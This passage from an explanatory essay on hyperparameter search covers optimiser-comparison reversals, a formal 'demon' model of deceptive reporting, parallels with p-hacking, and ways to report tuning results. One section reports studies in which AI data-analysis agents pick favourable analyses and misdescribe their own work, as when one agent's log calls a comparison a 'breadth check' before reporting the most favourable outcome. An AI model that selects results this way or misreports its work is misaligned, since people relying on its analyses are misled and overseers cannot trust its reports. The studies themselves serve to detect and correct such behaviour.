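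At these settings, Adam behaves mostly like momentum on this task. Choi and colleagues argue that an optimiser's name should include the list of hyperparameters that the researcher may tune. Adam with $\epsilon$ fixed at its default and Adam with $\epsilon$ tuned are then two different optimisers, so the results of Choi and colleagues no longer contradict those of Wilson and colleagues.

On other tasks, more tuning reversed the ranking. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, Adam lost to momentum when Choi and colleagues tuned only a constant learning rate, but beat it when they tuned everything. The best value of $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so no single new default would have worked for all of them.

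Cooper and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, running each configuration five times. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam did worse than the other optimisers, as in the original experiment. It also did worse when they added small values of $\epsilon$, near the default, to the search. When they included large values, Adam matched the other optimisers.

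They picked the best configurations by test accuracy, which favours whichever method has the larger search, in this case Adam. This selection bias probably doesn't explain the change, because they tuned every optimiser this way, and Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings rarely change when all the models have that advantage. Choi and colleagues also got the same result when they chose configurations on validation data.

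The second search showed only that Adam is no worse than SGD. Cooper and colleagues count this as the opposite conclusion because "SGD outperforms Adam" and "SGD does not outperform Adam" can't both be true. In another of their examples, the ranking does reverse. They trained an LSTM on Wikitext-2 with momentum and with Nesterov's method, a variant of momentum. Nesterov won when they searched learning rates of 1 and every multiple of 5 up to 40, and momentum won when they searched only 10, 20, 30 and 40. Nesterov's best rate must therefore have been one that the shorter list skipped.

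### Why a significance test does not help

Wilson and colleagues found a gap of 1.95 points between SGD and RMSProp. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, as they are in the paper's charts, the gap is about 18 times its standard error. A significance test would correctly reject the null hypothesis that the two optimisers are equally good at these settings.

Like the first, Cooper and colleagues' second search gave tight error bars and correct results for the configurations they tried. The two searches disagree only when someone generalises from those configurations to the optimisers themselves. Running more seeds doesn't help, because it gives no information about configurations that nobody ran.

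Cooper and colleagues use modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, rather than probability to account for the choice of search space. Treating that choice as random would require a probability for each search space a researcher might have used. They object that researchers don't draw their search spaces from any distribution, and that it's unclear how anyone would choose a distribution.

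### A demon with a time budget

In the formal account, a log records everything about one hyperparameter search, including the code, the seed, the search space, every result and the total time. A reader draws conclusions from a set of logs by some fixed rule, such as comparing each method's best configuration.

Cooper and colleagues then imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, who wants to mislead the reader. At each step the demon can run a new search with any permitted search space and seed, erase some of the logs, or stop and hand over the remaining ones. The demon can't invent results or predict the random numbers that a seed will produce.

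Two symbols describe what can happen:

- $\Diamond_t\, p$ means that the demon could bring about $p$ within time $t$. More exactly, the demon has a strategy that is certain to make $p$ true and takes no more than $t$ on average.
- $\mathcal{B}p$ means that the reader concludes $p$. The reader never concludes both $p$ and not-$p$ from the same logs, but may conclude neither.

The demon can meet the requirement of certainty by repeating a search until it succeeds. Suppose a search takes 10 hours and has a one in 20 chance of favouring the wrong method. The demon reruns it with new seeds, erases the failures and succeeds after 200 hours on average, so this strategy needs a time budget of at least 200 hours.

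A way of running experiments and drawing conclusions is non-deceptive for a budget $t$ if, for every statement $p$,

$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p\right)$$

In words, if some strategy within the budget could lead the reader to conclude $p$, then no strategy within the budget could lead them to conclude not-$p$. The optimiser example breaks this condition. If $p$ is "SGD outperforms Adam", a demon could lead the reader to either conclusion by choosing which of the two search logs to show.

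The time budget matters because, with unlimited time, the demon could keep searching until even the most unlikely result turned up by chance. Cooper and colleagues suggest setting $t$ to the most time that anyone could reasonably spend on the search.

### Concluding only what every group of trials supports

A sceptical reader can always avoid deception by following the rule

$$\mathcal{B}_* p \equiv \mathcal{B}p \wedge \neg \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p$$

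The sceptical reader concludes $p$ only if an ordinary reader would conclude it and no demon with budget $t$ could get the ordinary reader to conclude not-$p$. To deceive the sceptical reader, the demon would have to be able to lead them to either conclusion. Leading them to $p$ requires that the demon can't get the ordinary reader to conclude not-$p$, while leading them to not-$p$ requires that it can, so the deception is impossible.

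The rule is hard to use because it requires knowing everything that a demon could do. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a practical version based on random search:

1. Run $K \times R$ random trials, all drawn from the same search distribution.
2. Split them into $R$ groups of $K$ trials.
3. Draw a conclusion from each group as if it were the whole study.
4. Conclude $p$ only if all $R$ groups support it.

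A demon who wants a false conclusion now needs every group to be misleading, and the chance of that falls quickly as $R$ grows. If there were ten groups and each had a 70 percent chance of being misleading, all ten would be misleading less than 3 percent of the time.

The defence fails if the demon can choose a search distribution that makes every group misleading, so the guarantee needs a limit on how much the permitted distributions differ. Theorem 1 assumes that no set of configurations is more than $e^\gamma$ times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another. The procedure is then non-deceptive for a budget of $t$ trials if

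$$R \geq \sqrt{\frac{t\, e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

For example, $\gamma = 0.1$ allows one distribution to make a configuration about 10 percent more likely than another does. With this value and groups of 10 trials, the formula requires 53 groups, or 530 trials, against a demon with 10,000 trials, and 522 groups, or 5,220 trials, against a demon with a million. An honest researcher thus needs only about ten times as many trials when the demon has a hundred times as many.

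This advantage depends heavily on $\gamma$. If one distribution can make a configuration twice as likely as another does, the formula requires 1,012 groups, or 10,120 trials. The demon can run only 10,000 trials, so it couldn't produce a log that long, and the guarantee is trivial. The formula gives a sufficient number of groups, not the smallest possible one, but the number of trials needed rises steeply with $\gamma$ either way.

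The theorem also doesn't cover the disagreement over Adam. A search with $\epsilon$ fixed at $10^{-8}$ and a search with $\epsilon$ above $10^{10}$ have no configurations in common, so no finite $\gamma$ satisfies the assumption. Before applying the theorem, researchers would have to agree that one of the two searches is unreasonable.

### What happened when they tested the defence

Cooper and colleagues repeated the VGG16 experiment with a version of this defence. They first searched for a sensible range of $\epsilon$, starting with $10^{-12}$ to $10^{12}$ and moving towards the best results, and settled on $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$. Then they ran 200 random trials for each of SGD, momentum and Adam.

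They relaxed the rule that all groups must agree. Their program drew 11 logs at random, took the majority conclusion, and repeated this 10,000 times. It accepted a conclusion only if the share of draws whose majority supported it reached a chosen threshold. The table shows the results for the original claim that the non-adaptive optimiser outperforms Adam.

| Comparison | Share supporting the claim | Share against the claim | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
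|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam | 0.213 | 0.788 | Reject the claim | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Momentum and Adam | 0.168 | 0.832 | Reject the claim | Reject the claim | No conclusion |

The program never supported the original claim, but it rejected the claim only at the looser thresholds. The shares also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a majority vote exaggerates a small lead. If single comparisons went against the claim 62 percent of the time, about 80 percent of majority votes over 11 comparisons would too. The 10,000 votes all reuse the same 600 trials, so they are not independent.

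Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this test, since the theorem's proof requires all the groups to agree. With $\epsilon$ at $10^{10}$ or more, Adam is practically momentum, so the test mainly shows that Adam can keep up with momentum by imitating it. Momentum's own accuracy ranged from about 10 percent, which is no better than guessing, to about 92 percent. Combining many trials therefore makes sense, because a conclusion from one unlucky run could easily have been wrong.

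### Objections to the demon and the defence

Cooper and colleagues defend a standard that may seem too strict, since no real researcher behaves like the demon. They argue that the demon stands for the worst case, and that a defence against it also covers weaker adversaries and honest accidents. The Adam reversal didn't require the demon's resources, as Choi and colleagues needed only about 40 trials per optimiser.

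But the example doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Cooper's later dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), explains that the team chose the example partly because they were certain of the outcome before running anything, since Adam's update practically becomes momentum when $\epsilon$ is large. The re-evaluations of language models, GANs and metric learning are better evidence that the problem is common.

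A more serious limitation is that the guarantee concerns consistency, not truth. A reader who never concludes anything is non-deceptive, and so is one who declares SGD the winner whatever the logs contain. If everyone agreed to leave $\epsilon$ at its default, the groups of trials might all support the claim that SGD beats Adam, and the claim would pass the defence. Cooper and colleagues say they promise nothing about which algorithm is better. They argue for consistency on the grounds that a researcher who could just as easily have concluded the opposite doesn't know the conclusion, even if it is true. This seems right, but it makes consistency only a minimum requirement, and a reader still needs other reasons to believe the result.

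The conclusion then depends on which searches count as reasonable. Cooper and colleagues leave that judgment to the machine learning community, and suggest widening each range until performance starts to get worse. Wilson and colleagues had already done much the same for the learning rate. The advice helps only with hyperparameters that researchers think to vary, and Wilson and colleagues hadn't thought of $\epsilon$ as one that mattered.

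Choi and colleagues point out that giving every optimiser the same search ranges isn't necessarily fair, because hyperparameters with similar names can have different units in different optimisers. They used preliminary experiments to choose a separate search space for each one, but admit that their first guesses drew on past experience, and that nobody can measure the effort that went into gaining it.

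Formánek (2025), in *Are hyperparameters vibes?*, doubts that anyone can fully justify a search space. To restrict a search, researchers need further settings, such as the limits of the range, and those need justification too. Formánek borrows the philosopher Hans Albert's argument that every chain of reasons must continue forever, become circular, or stop at something people simply accept. Practitioners usually rely on settings that have worked before, but Formánek argues that past success can't show that those settings are the best.

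This is a good argument against claiming that a search space is the correct one. It is weaker against a claim that names its search space, because a reader who rejects that space can still see what the researchers found within it. Cooper's dissertation suggests that narrower claims could help avoid deception. If Wilson and colleagues had limited their claim to adaptive optimisers with small values of $\epsilon$, the later search would not have contradicted it.

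The defence can also leave researchers with no conclusion, as it did at the 0.9 threshold. Abstaining is sensible when two methods are nearly tied, but someone still has to pick an optimiser. Reporting several narrower conclusions is often more useful. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) does this for AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, and Muon, a newer optimiser that updates whole matrices of weights together. The study trained two language models and two image classifiers with each optimiser, starting both optimisers from the same initial weights.

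With equal amounts of training data, Muon won all 20 paired comparisons of test loss. With equal running time, Muon led on images but AdamW led on language, and Muon's own calculations took up over half the training time. The study also estimated that a user who tried just one random configuration would fall short of the best result by an average of 13.66 percent with Muon and 7.52 percent with AdamW, so AdamW is the safer choice for someone who can't tune.

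## Is hyperparameter search a form of p-hacking?

The disagreement over Adam resembles p-hacking. In both cases, careful researchers can make different reasonable choices and reach opposite conclusions, and a reader who sees only one report can't tell what the other choices would have shown. Several groups have gone further and argued that hyperparameter search is machine learning's version of p-hacking.

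Bell and Kampman make the charge most directly. They say deep learning has the same problem as psychology when researchers search over hyperparameters to find the result they want, and that false positives are almost certain if the search space is large enough.

Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) describe such a search in practice in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*. A group assigns several graduate students to improve a network by trial and error, a method jokingly called "grad student descent". The students start from an existing model, change something, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat this until they have a publishable result and "an explanation is forged". Gencoglu and colleagues compare this to p-hacking and call it SotA-hacking, from "state of the art", the best published result on a task. They write as insiders, say they blame nobody in particular, and don't estimate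 how common the practice is.

Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) compare the errors of social psychology and machine learning in *The worst of both worlds*. They argue that psychologists implicitly optimise for statistical significance, and machine learning researchers for beating the state of the art. Herrmann and colleagues also count SOTA-hacking among questionable research practices, and say that it has sometimes become more rewarding than heeding the many warnings against it. They blame a general lack of awareness and the pressure to publish positive results, and don't think anyone caused this deliberately.

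These critics differ in emphasis, but their shared argument has four steps:

1. Researchers could defensibly have made many different choices.
2. They choose after seeing the results.
3. They report only the choice that came out well.
4. Their report therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Choosing without meaning to cheat

A researcher can go wrong in this way even when they run only one analysis, because the problem depends on how many analyses they might have run if the data had come out differently. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken made this point in a 2013 manuscript, *The garden of forking paths*, which Bell and Kampman cite.

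Suppose a researcher measures two unrelated outcomes, looks at the group averages, and tests only the outcome with the clearer difference. If neither effect exists, the chance of a significant result is $1 - 0.95^2$, or just under 10 percent. That is the same as if they had tested both outcomes and reported the better one, even though they can truthfully say they ran a single test.

The same thing can happen when a team compares a new method with a baseline. If the new method wins, the team writes it up. If it loses, the team suspects the learning rate, changes it and tries again. When the two methods are equally good, each comparison is a coin toss, so the chance that the new method has won at least once in $k$ independent tries is

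$$1 - 0.5^k$$

which is 50 percent for one try, 88 percent for three and 97 percent for five. Half of these teams win at the first try and honestly report one comparison. A p-hacker needs 14 tries to pass one half, because each test has to reach the 0.05 threshold, but a bare comparison of scores starts there. Demanding a win by more than one standard deviation of the noise in the difference helps, but the chance is still 16 percent for one try and 58 percent for five.

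### What AI analysts do when they have a choice

People rarely write down the analyses they considered and dropped, so forking paths are hard to observe, but AI agents that analyse data can record every step. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents four datasets and a question about each, including whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions described a belief, such as a favourable or unfavourable view of immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, seeing each round's results before planning the next, and then chose one model to report.

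Agents with opposing beliefs reported different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. On immigration, the gap between the two groups was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same surveys. Scrambling the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round. They diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when each agent picked its final model. For example, when simple models showed a small negative effect of immigration, an agent could defensibly take this as evidence, or suspect that differences between countries were distorting the estimate and try another model. An agent with anti-immigration views accepted the result, while one with pro-immigration views tried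 another model.

The finished reports gave little sign of this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 final analyses, and a majority of three human experts passed 31 of 40 sampled analyses. The experts often disagreed with one another, so the pass rates are approximate, but analyses from both sides passed.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the immigration experiment that November on a corrected version of the data. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, behaved much as before. No agent using either of two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

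The newer agents still selected their results when the task rewarded it. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. They also asked agents for the most statistically compelling result in real data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants and the minimum wage. To detect selection in the restaurant data, they reran each agent on many random subsamples and counted how often it chose its original analysis again. A ratio of 1 in the last column below means that the agent chose the analysis equally often whether or not it looked favourable.

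| Agent | Significant finding when no effect existed | Rate of choosing the same analysis when it looked favourable, relative to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1.72 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | – |

With the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the request, writing that choosing the smallest p value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. It often recognised the famous study, but it also refused when the researchers disguised the data. Yet it reported a significant finding in 74 percent of the simulated trials, none of which contained a real effect.

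An agent's description of its own work was also unreliable. While preparing a brief on immigration for an imaginary think tank, GPT-6-Luna wrote in its log that comparing six outcomes was only a "breadth check", but it then reported the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". In reruns, it chose this analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it was not.

These percentages are good evidence for the first two steps of the critics' argument, that an analyst can choose an analysis based on its results without intending to, and that each analysis can be sound by itself. They don't show how often deep learning results are wrong, because the agents were analysing surveys and trials.

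### Tuning changes the thing being measured

Hyperparameter search involves the first two steps almost by definition, since its purpose is to choose by results. But that alone is no reason to object. A psychologist who changes the cut-off for "too fast" responses changes only the analysis of the same reaction times, whereas a team that changes the learning rate gets a different network, which may really be better. A hospital that uses a network to read X-rays is no worse off if the developers tried 500 configurations first, provided that the one they chose works.

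In their list of 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions, Gundersen and colleagues distinguish p-hacking, which affects how researchers interpret results, from selective tuning, which changes the results themselves. Bell and Kampman also caution that their own comparison is limited because machine learning is fundamentally an applied discipline, even at its most scientific.

Hullman and colleagues accept that a paper reporting a high benchmark score has contributed an engineering artifact, meaning a tool that others can use, but they say the field often confuses such tools with scientific knowledge. The people who build benchmarks rarely describe the population their data come from in enough detail for anyone to draw a second sample, so new data can't easily refute the result. A team can defend its search by saying that it was only building a tool, but then it can't also claim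 to have shown that its method is better in general.

### What held-out data can check

A p-hacker uses the same participants' data to choose an analysis and to test it. A machine learning team that keeps its test set out of the search can try 5,000 configurations and still get an unbiased final score. A psychologist can get the same protection by repeating the study with new participants, but a machine learning team only has to set some data aside.

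Many teams don't keep validation and test data separate. Fregonara and colleagues point out that PyTorch's official example program for training image classifiers scores the network after each pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The scores come from ImageNet's public validation images, which are also used as the test set. The published programs for three well-known image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, label these images "test" data. Other fields that have adopted machine learning have similar problems. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed the literature and found leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training, in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. This isn't an error rate, because they were collecting problems that others had found.

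Even a perfectly clean test set can't show whether a comparison was fair. New data exposes results that came from luck. If someone repeated the experiment with the Beatles song on new participants, the difference in age would almost certainly disappear. But if a team barely tunes its baseline, the new method will win again on new test images and with new seeds, because the gap is real for those two configurations. To find out whether the baseline was undertuned, someone has to tune it again.

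### An inflated difference instead of a false p value

Many deep learning papers report no p value. Hullman and colleagues observe that researchers often report a single score for each model with no measure of uncertainty. P-hacking makes the error rate attached to a p value false, but a claim of "0.5 points better" has no stated error rate, so hyperparameter search distorts the size of the difference instead.

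Suppose method A is new and method B is the baseline. Let $q$ be the true score of each method's best configuration, $u$ the amount by which the chosen configuration falls short of it, and $b$ the inflation that comes from choosing a configuration on the data used for the final score. On average, the gap that the team reports is

$$(q_A - q_B) + (u_B - u_A) + (b_A - b_B)$$

Suppose the two methods are equally good at their best, so the first bracket is zero. The team has tuned its method to within 0.1 points of its best, but the baseline, with settings from an old paper, is 0.8 points below its best. The team also chose its configuration on the test set, which added 0.5 points to its score and nothing to the baseline's. The reported gap is then 0 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 points. New test data would remove the 0.5, and retuning the baseline would remove nearly all the rest.

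P-hacking is therefore a poor literal description of the error, although p-hacked studies also exaggerate effects. Small, noisy studies reach significance mainly when chance has made the effect look large, and Hullman and colleagues say this produces published effects that seem suspiciously big.

Doubts about results are also easier to settle in machine learning. Herrmann and colleagues note that its researchers experiment on algorithms instead of people, with more control, larger samples and lower costs. Critics of the language models, GANs and recommender systems could tune the baselines and rerun the comparisons. But some models cost millions of dollars to train, and Hullman and colleagues say that many researchers can't even attempt to replicate some of those results.

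### Leaving out the runs that lost

The critics are probably right that researchers report mainly what worked. Hullman and colleagues say that authors often omit how many models they trained and which attempts failed before the one they highlight. Gencoglu and colleagues add that reviewers and journals also prefer positive results, so it is hard to say how much authors are to blame. They think that because failures go unreported, other groups waste effort on methods that someone has already found to be inferior.

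Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67 percent admitted to selective reporting. They suggest running a similar survey of machine learning researchers.

Miao and colleagues estimated how selection affects published analyses. They pooled 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that their agents had produced and an AI reviewer had passed. They then gave each human analysis an "m-value", which is twice the share of the pool with results at least as extreme in the same direction. If the human researchers had picked at random from such a pool, about 5 percent of their analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5 percent did, as did 40 percent of the statistically significant human analyses. Some of the excess may come from differences between people and agents, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents hadn't tried.

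Leaving out failed attempts does not always mislead the reader. A psychologist who reports one analysis out of ten hides evidence against the claimed effect. But if a team tries 200 configurations and claims only that one of them reaches 90 percent, the other 199 scores have no bearing on that claim. Those scores matter a great deal if the team claims that its method is easy to use or generally better.

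### The case for benchmarks

The strongest reply to the critics comes from evidence about benchmarks. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht worked together on some of the studies that looked for harm from years of reusing the same test data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes benchmarking as ranking models on a test set and letting their builders compete. Hardt lists the usual objections that competitive pressure tends to spoil any measurement, that researchers may overfit the test set, and that good scores may not carry over to the real world.

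Models kept almost the same order when tested on new images collected for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If tuning on a benchmark were large-scale p-hacking, the results should have collapsed on new data instead, as many did in psychology's replication crisis. Roelofs and colleagues, including Hardt and Recht, concluded from Kaggle competitions that holding out test data is robust across many kinds of data, models and analysts.

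Benchmarks also remove many of the choices that make p-hacking possible. On a benchmark with one test set and one score, a researcher can't add a second outcome or recruit more participants. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of benchmarking in 1959, in a doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and mailed the data to other researchers.

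This is good evidence against the claim that progress on these benchmarks was an illusion, but it is much weaker evidence that the comparisons within a typical paper are fair. Entries on a public leaderboard are usually tuned by people who want them to win, whereas in a paper one team tunes every method and wants only one of them to win. A new test set would preserve the resulting order, because the poorly tuned baselines would do badly on the new data too.

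Researchers can also choose which benchmarks to use. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of methods for survival prediction, which estimate the time until an event such as a patient's death. The methods' ranking depended so heavily on the datasets, the performance measure and the way of combining results that any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank.

### How the answer depends on the claim

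Whether hyperparameter search resembles p-hacking depends largely on what the researchers claim to have found.

The comparison with p-hacking fails when a paper claims only that some configuration reaches a certain score, because a search is the normal way to find one. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, substantially outperformed all earlier methods in CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins before the laboratory results are public. Its developers could try as many configurations as they liked beforehand without making the predictions any less accurate. The score does have to come from data not used in the search, because a network chosen for its test score will probably do a little worse on new data.

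For the claim **"A beats B,"** the comparison with p-hacking holds if one method had an advantage in tuning or in the data used for selection. Fregonara and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Koleiev and co-workers deliberately tuned a single model on the test data for the ADMET leaderboards, which rank predictions of how the body handles a drug and whether the drug is toxic. The model climbed into the top ranks. When Fregonara's group gave every model the same advantage, the rankings barely changed. In the formula for the reported gap, the second and third brackets cancel if both methods are tuned equally well and both teams make their choices on the same kind of data. The remaining claim compares the two methods only within the search spaces the researchers used. A different search space could still reverse it, which is the problem of hyperparameter deception.

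The comparison with p-hacking holds best for claims of the form "A wins because of component C." A team that has made 30 changes to reach a good score has 30 possible explanations for it, and can pick the most interesting one after seeing the results. This is HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). Held-out data does not prevent it, because a new test set can confirm that A wins without showing why.

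Gencoglu and colleagues give an example from neural architecture search, where a program designs the network. Researchers had built elaborate search strategies and reported excellent networks. Sciuto and co-workers then found that the leading methods' search strategies did no better than random ones, and Li and Talwalkar found that a random search that stopped poor candidates early was competitive on two standard tasks. The networks may have been as good as reported, but their performance did not come from the elaborate search strategies.

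Researchers usually check such an explanation with an ablation, removing one component and seeing how far the score falls. An ablation can also mislead if the hyperparameters stay fixed. In the invented digit example, the team chose a learning rate of 0.03 with the new layer in place. Removing the layer at that rate lowers accuracy by half a point, but the network without it does just as well at a rate of 0.01, so the drop doesn't show that the layer matters. To test the explanation, the team has to tune the network again after removing the layer.

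### Would corrections for multiple testing help?

Statisticians have long had ways to correct for running many tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Someone who runs 20 tests then needs a p value of 0.0025 or less instead of 0.05, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent even when the tests are not independent.

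This approach carries over well when the claim concerns particular settings from a list fixed in advance. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) treats choosing settings for an already trained model as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. It compares this to an online shop testing several changes to its website, where the null hypothesis for each change is that it doesn't improve on the current site. Suppose a developer has 20 possible cut-offs for when a model should decline to answer, and needs an error rate below 5 percent on the questions it does answer. The null hypothesis for each cut-off is that it misses this target. The developer tests all 20 on data the model has not seen and keeps only those that pass the corrected threshold. The chance of keeping any cut-off that misses the target is then at most 5 percent.

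The same correction does very little for a claim that A beats B, because it accounts for luck and the main problem is often unequal tuning. The gap that Wilson and colleagues found between SGD and RMSProp would survive a Bonferroni correction for thousands of tries, but it disappeared when Choi and colleagues widened the search. Herrmann and colleagues say more generally that adding significance tests to a biased experiment gives little insight. They also note that the theory behind the tests assumes a random sample from a defined population, and the datasets in a typical comparison aren't one.

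The correction also requires the number of tests, which nobody knows in practice. A graduate student who looks at each result before deciding what to try next has no fixed list of tests to count, and because of forking paths, the analyses the student would have tried if the results had been different count as well. One solution is to limit what the researcher can learn from the test data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a system that answers questions about held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm, one whose answers would hardly change if any single data point were different. The guarantee holds even when each answer influences the next question. This protects the held-out score from overfitting, but it doesn't ensure that researchers tune the baseline.

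The AI analysts often tried to correct their own p values. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't work, because the agents had also chosen which analyses to correct for after looking at the data. They propose replaying the agent instead. Let $u$ be the original p value, $a_1$ the share of reruns in which the agent chooses the same analysis when it gives a p value of $u$ or less on the subsample, and $a_0$ the share when it doesn't. The corrected p value is

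$$\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not the result looks good, $a_1$ and $a_0$ are equal and the corrected value is $u$. If it chooses the analysis only when the result looks good, $a_0$ is zero and the corrected value is 1. In the restaurant data, GPT-6-Luna's original p value was 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6 percent of the favourable reruns and 7.2 percent of the others, so the corrected value was 0.043.

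In the simulated trials with no real effects, this method cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98 percent to 5.1 percent. It also made real effects harder to detect. When the researchers added an effect that a test planned in advance would have detected 79 percent of the time, the corrected test detected it 50 percent of the time.

Replaying could work for an automated hyperparameter search, which is also a program that can be rerun on different data. It would take a lot of compute, since every replay means another full search, and it can't account for changes that people made by hand. It would also miss a search that is consistently unfair. A program that always gives the new method 50 tries and the baseline only one would produce the same result on nearly every subsample, so the correction would barely change the p value.

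## How to report performance across settings

Researchers usually report the best score that a search found for each method and discard the rest. The discarded scores show how easily a method reached its best result, and whether another method would have scored higher if both had fewer tries. Researchers can report this information in several ways, some of which need no extra training.

### Expected validation performance

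Suppose a team tries four random configurations of method A, which score 70, 72, 74 and 80 on validation data. Method B scores 75 whatever its settings. A table of best scores shows 80 for A and 75 for B. But someone who can try only one configuration should expect 74 from A, the average of the four scores, and would do better on average with B.

Expected validation performance is the best validation score a researcher can expect from a given tuning budget. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting it as a curve against the number of tries. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already shown how to calculate the expected best result of several runs.

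The calculation uses the scores from a random search. Sort the $N$ scores from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_N$, and let them stand in for all the scores that a random configuration might get. One random draw is then at most $v_i$ with probability $i/N$. The best of $n$ draws is at most $v_i$ only if every draw is, which has probability $(i/N)^n$. Subtracting the same probability for the next lower score gives the chance that the best is exactly $v_i$, so the expected best is

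$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

For two tries of method A, the four scores get weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best score is 76. B is therefore better with one try, and A is better with two. The table continues the calculation and adds a corrected estimate, explained below.

| Tries | Expected best of A | Corrected estimate | Score of B | Chance that A's best beats B |
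|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 75 | 25% |
| 2 | 76.0 | 76.7 | 75 | 44% |
| 3 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 75 | 58% |
| 4 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 75 | 68% |

The last column shows that most people who try A twice will still end up below 75, even though A's average after two tries is higher than B's. A's lead depends on finding the one configuration that scores 80. Dodge and colleagues recommend shading the curve with its standard deviation, which would make this variation visible.

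"Show Your Work" (Dodge et al., 2019) plots the expected best score against the number of hyperparameter configurations tried. One example compares logistic regression, a simple linear method, with a convolutional network at sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades, from negative to positive. After 50 random configurations of each, the best scores were 39.8 percent for logistic regression and 40.5 percent for the network, so the usual table would rank the network first. With fewer than 10 tries, though, logistic regression had the higher expected score. Each try took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression and 39 seconds on a graphics processor for the network, so logistic regression would stay ahead for longer on a curve drawn against time.

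In another test, Dodge and colleagues plotted performance against time. Earlier researchers had concluded that keeping ELMo, a pretrained language model, fixed works better than training it further on the new task. Dodge and colleagues found the same for budgets of about six hours to a day. With less than two hours, simple word vectors did better than either, and with ten days, further training did best.

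The curve can also suggest how much unreported tuning a published score needed. For a question-answering model called BiDAF, a random search took about 55 tries, or 18 days on one graphics processor, before its expected best score matched the published one. An expert might have needed far fewer tries, so these figures estimate the computing time someone else would need to match the score.

The curve requires no extra training runs if the team has already run a random search. Its formula assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply to Bayesian optimisation or to adjusting values by hand. The curve can't predict performance for more tries than the team ran, and it changes with the search space. Luck also inflates its scores, because they come from picking the best of several noisy validation results.

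Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula gives too low a value on average for any budget above one try. This happens because the formula draws with replacement, so a "second try" can be the same configuration as the first, as it is in four of the 16 ordered pairs of A's scores. The paper's correction averages only over sets of different tries. A has six such pairs, and their best scores average 76.7, compared with 76 under the original formula.

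In simulations based on real results from two document classifiers, with 25 tries of each, the original formula on average ranked the wrong classifier higher at budgets of 20 to 25. Tang and colleagues also found that, at a budget of 20, confidence intervals made by resampling the scores contained the true value only about 70 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95 percent.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that their formula was biased but still recommended it. The corrected estimate varies more from one set of tries to another, and it had a higher mean squared error in their simulations. They also simulated researchers who ran 15 to 30 tries of two text classifiers and picked the one with the higher estimate. These researchers picked the worse classifier more often when they used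 the corrected estimate.

That last test is mainly evidence against ranking methods by their best scores, rather than against the correction. It compared the two methods at the end of each curve, where the corrected estimate is the best score observed, as the last row of the table shows. The two estimates hardly differ when the budget is much smaller than the number of tries, since with 50 tries only one pair in 50 would contain the same try twice. A team can avoid most of the dispute by reporting the curve only up to, say, half the number of tries it ran.

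### The probability that one method outperforms another

After the search, the team has one chosen configuration for each method and needs to know whether the difference between them is larger than luck. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend reporting the probability that A scores higher than B in a single run. The procedure is:

1. Train both methods $k$ times, with a new seed and a new division of the data for each pair of runs.
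2. Use the same division, and the same seed where possible, for both methods in a pair, so that an easy test set helps both.
3. Count the share of pairs in which A scored higher.
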